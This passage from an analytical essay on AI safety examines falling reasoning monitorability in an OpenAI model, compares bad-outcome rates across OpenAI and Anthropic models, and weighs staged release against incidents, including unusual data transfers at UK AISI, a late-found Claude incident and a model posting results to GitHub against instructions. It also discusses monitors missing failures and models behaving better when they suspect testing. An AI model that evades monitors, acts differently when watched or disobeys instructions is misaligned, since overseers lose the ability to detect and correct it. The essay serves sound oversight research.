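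The cause of Astra's decline is still in dispute. OpenAI attributes it to greater capability rather than to architecture or to any training pressure on the written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that the drop is too large for the earlier trend to explain. It discusses recurrent depth as a possible cause. A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers more than once on the same token, so it does more computation before writing anything. According to the post, Astra uses only a little of this, and OpenAI thinks the effect was minimal. The cause matters for the next model because a developer can remove an architectural feature more easily than it can avoid increasing capability.

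Training mistakes may also contribute. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that earlier Claude models had much more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's did, and suggests that Anthropic may have caused this by accidentally training on the reasoning. OpenAI made a similar mistake in some training runs for several GPT-5 models. It found no clear reduction in monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

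It is uncertain how much such mistakes matter. Outsiders could easily miss them, since a published description of a model's size, architecture and data wouldn't include them.

### Different conduct at the same time

If large models were becoming alike in conduct, leading models of the same period should behave similarly. OpenAI also gave three Claude models its computer tasks chosen to provoke bad outcomes. It used the same generic setup for every model and left out the extra safeguards that its products normally have:

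| Model | Developer | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 2.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 11.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 22.0% |

The highest rate is about nine times the lowest. OpenAI made this comparison itself, so it isn't independent support for the company's claims about Astra.

On this test, OpenAI's two models are at opposite ends of the table, with all three Claude models between them, so Astra is further from its predecessor than from any Claude model. Knowing the developer would not have been enough to predict either OpenAI model's figure.

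These results count against inferring similar conduct from similar representations, which is the last step of the argument for continuity. They don't refute convergence, which is a claim about representations, because two models may represent a harmful action in much the same way while only one of them avoids it.

### Learning from limited release

Supporters of iterative deployment reasonably reply that developers don't have to predict how the next model will behave if they can release it to a few people first, watch it closely and fix what goes wrong before it does much harm.

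OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports this. After pausing access, the company turned the failures into new tests and found that improving the model's performance on them also made it behave more safely in actual use. When OpenAI then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

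The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reaches a similar conclusion based on a different model. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before deploying Mythos Preview more widely inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The institute argues that testing before deployment is still necessary, but that control should centre on staged release, live monitoring and incident handling.

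The reply applies even if the new model doesn't resemble the old one at all, which is an advantage. But it requires failures to be visible and recoverable, and the record on both is mixed.

UK AISI's security team noticed its July incident quickly, detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began (UK AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Anthropic took much longer to find a January 2026 incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the incident because it left out the relevant set. Staff found it only in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. By then Anthropic had released several newer models without having learned from it. A later search of about 481 million records found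 nothing else as severe.

How much a limited release reveals depends heavily on the monitor. Suppose a failure happens once in 1,000 tasks and the trial covers 5,000. If the monitor catches 90% of failures, the chance of catching at least one during the trial is

$$1-(1-0.001\times 0.9)^{5000}\approx 99\%.$$

If it catches only 5%, the chance falls to about 22%, even though the model fails just as often. The decline in monitorability therefore weakens the method that was supposed to make surprises tolerable. Järviniemi and colleagues add that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in the company's own incident. More speculatively, a model that behaves better when it suspects a test might also behave better during a closely watched trial, and show its worst behaviour only after wider release.

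Recovery has gone fairly well so far. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. The institute resumed most of its work about two months after disclosing the incident. No one suffered real harm, partly because the attack on the software project failed.

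Even a minor failure can be impossible to undo. When OpenAI's model posted its results on GitHub against instructions, the company quickly closed the post, but other participants in the same public contest had already seen the method, and several later record entries built on it. This did no damage, because the method only sped up the training of a small language model. If the model had posted a dangerous discovery or a stolen password, pausing it couldn't have recalled that information either. A developer that publishes a model's weights can do even less, because it can't pause the copies that other people have downloaded.
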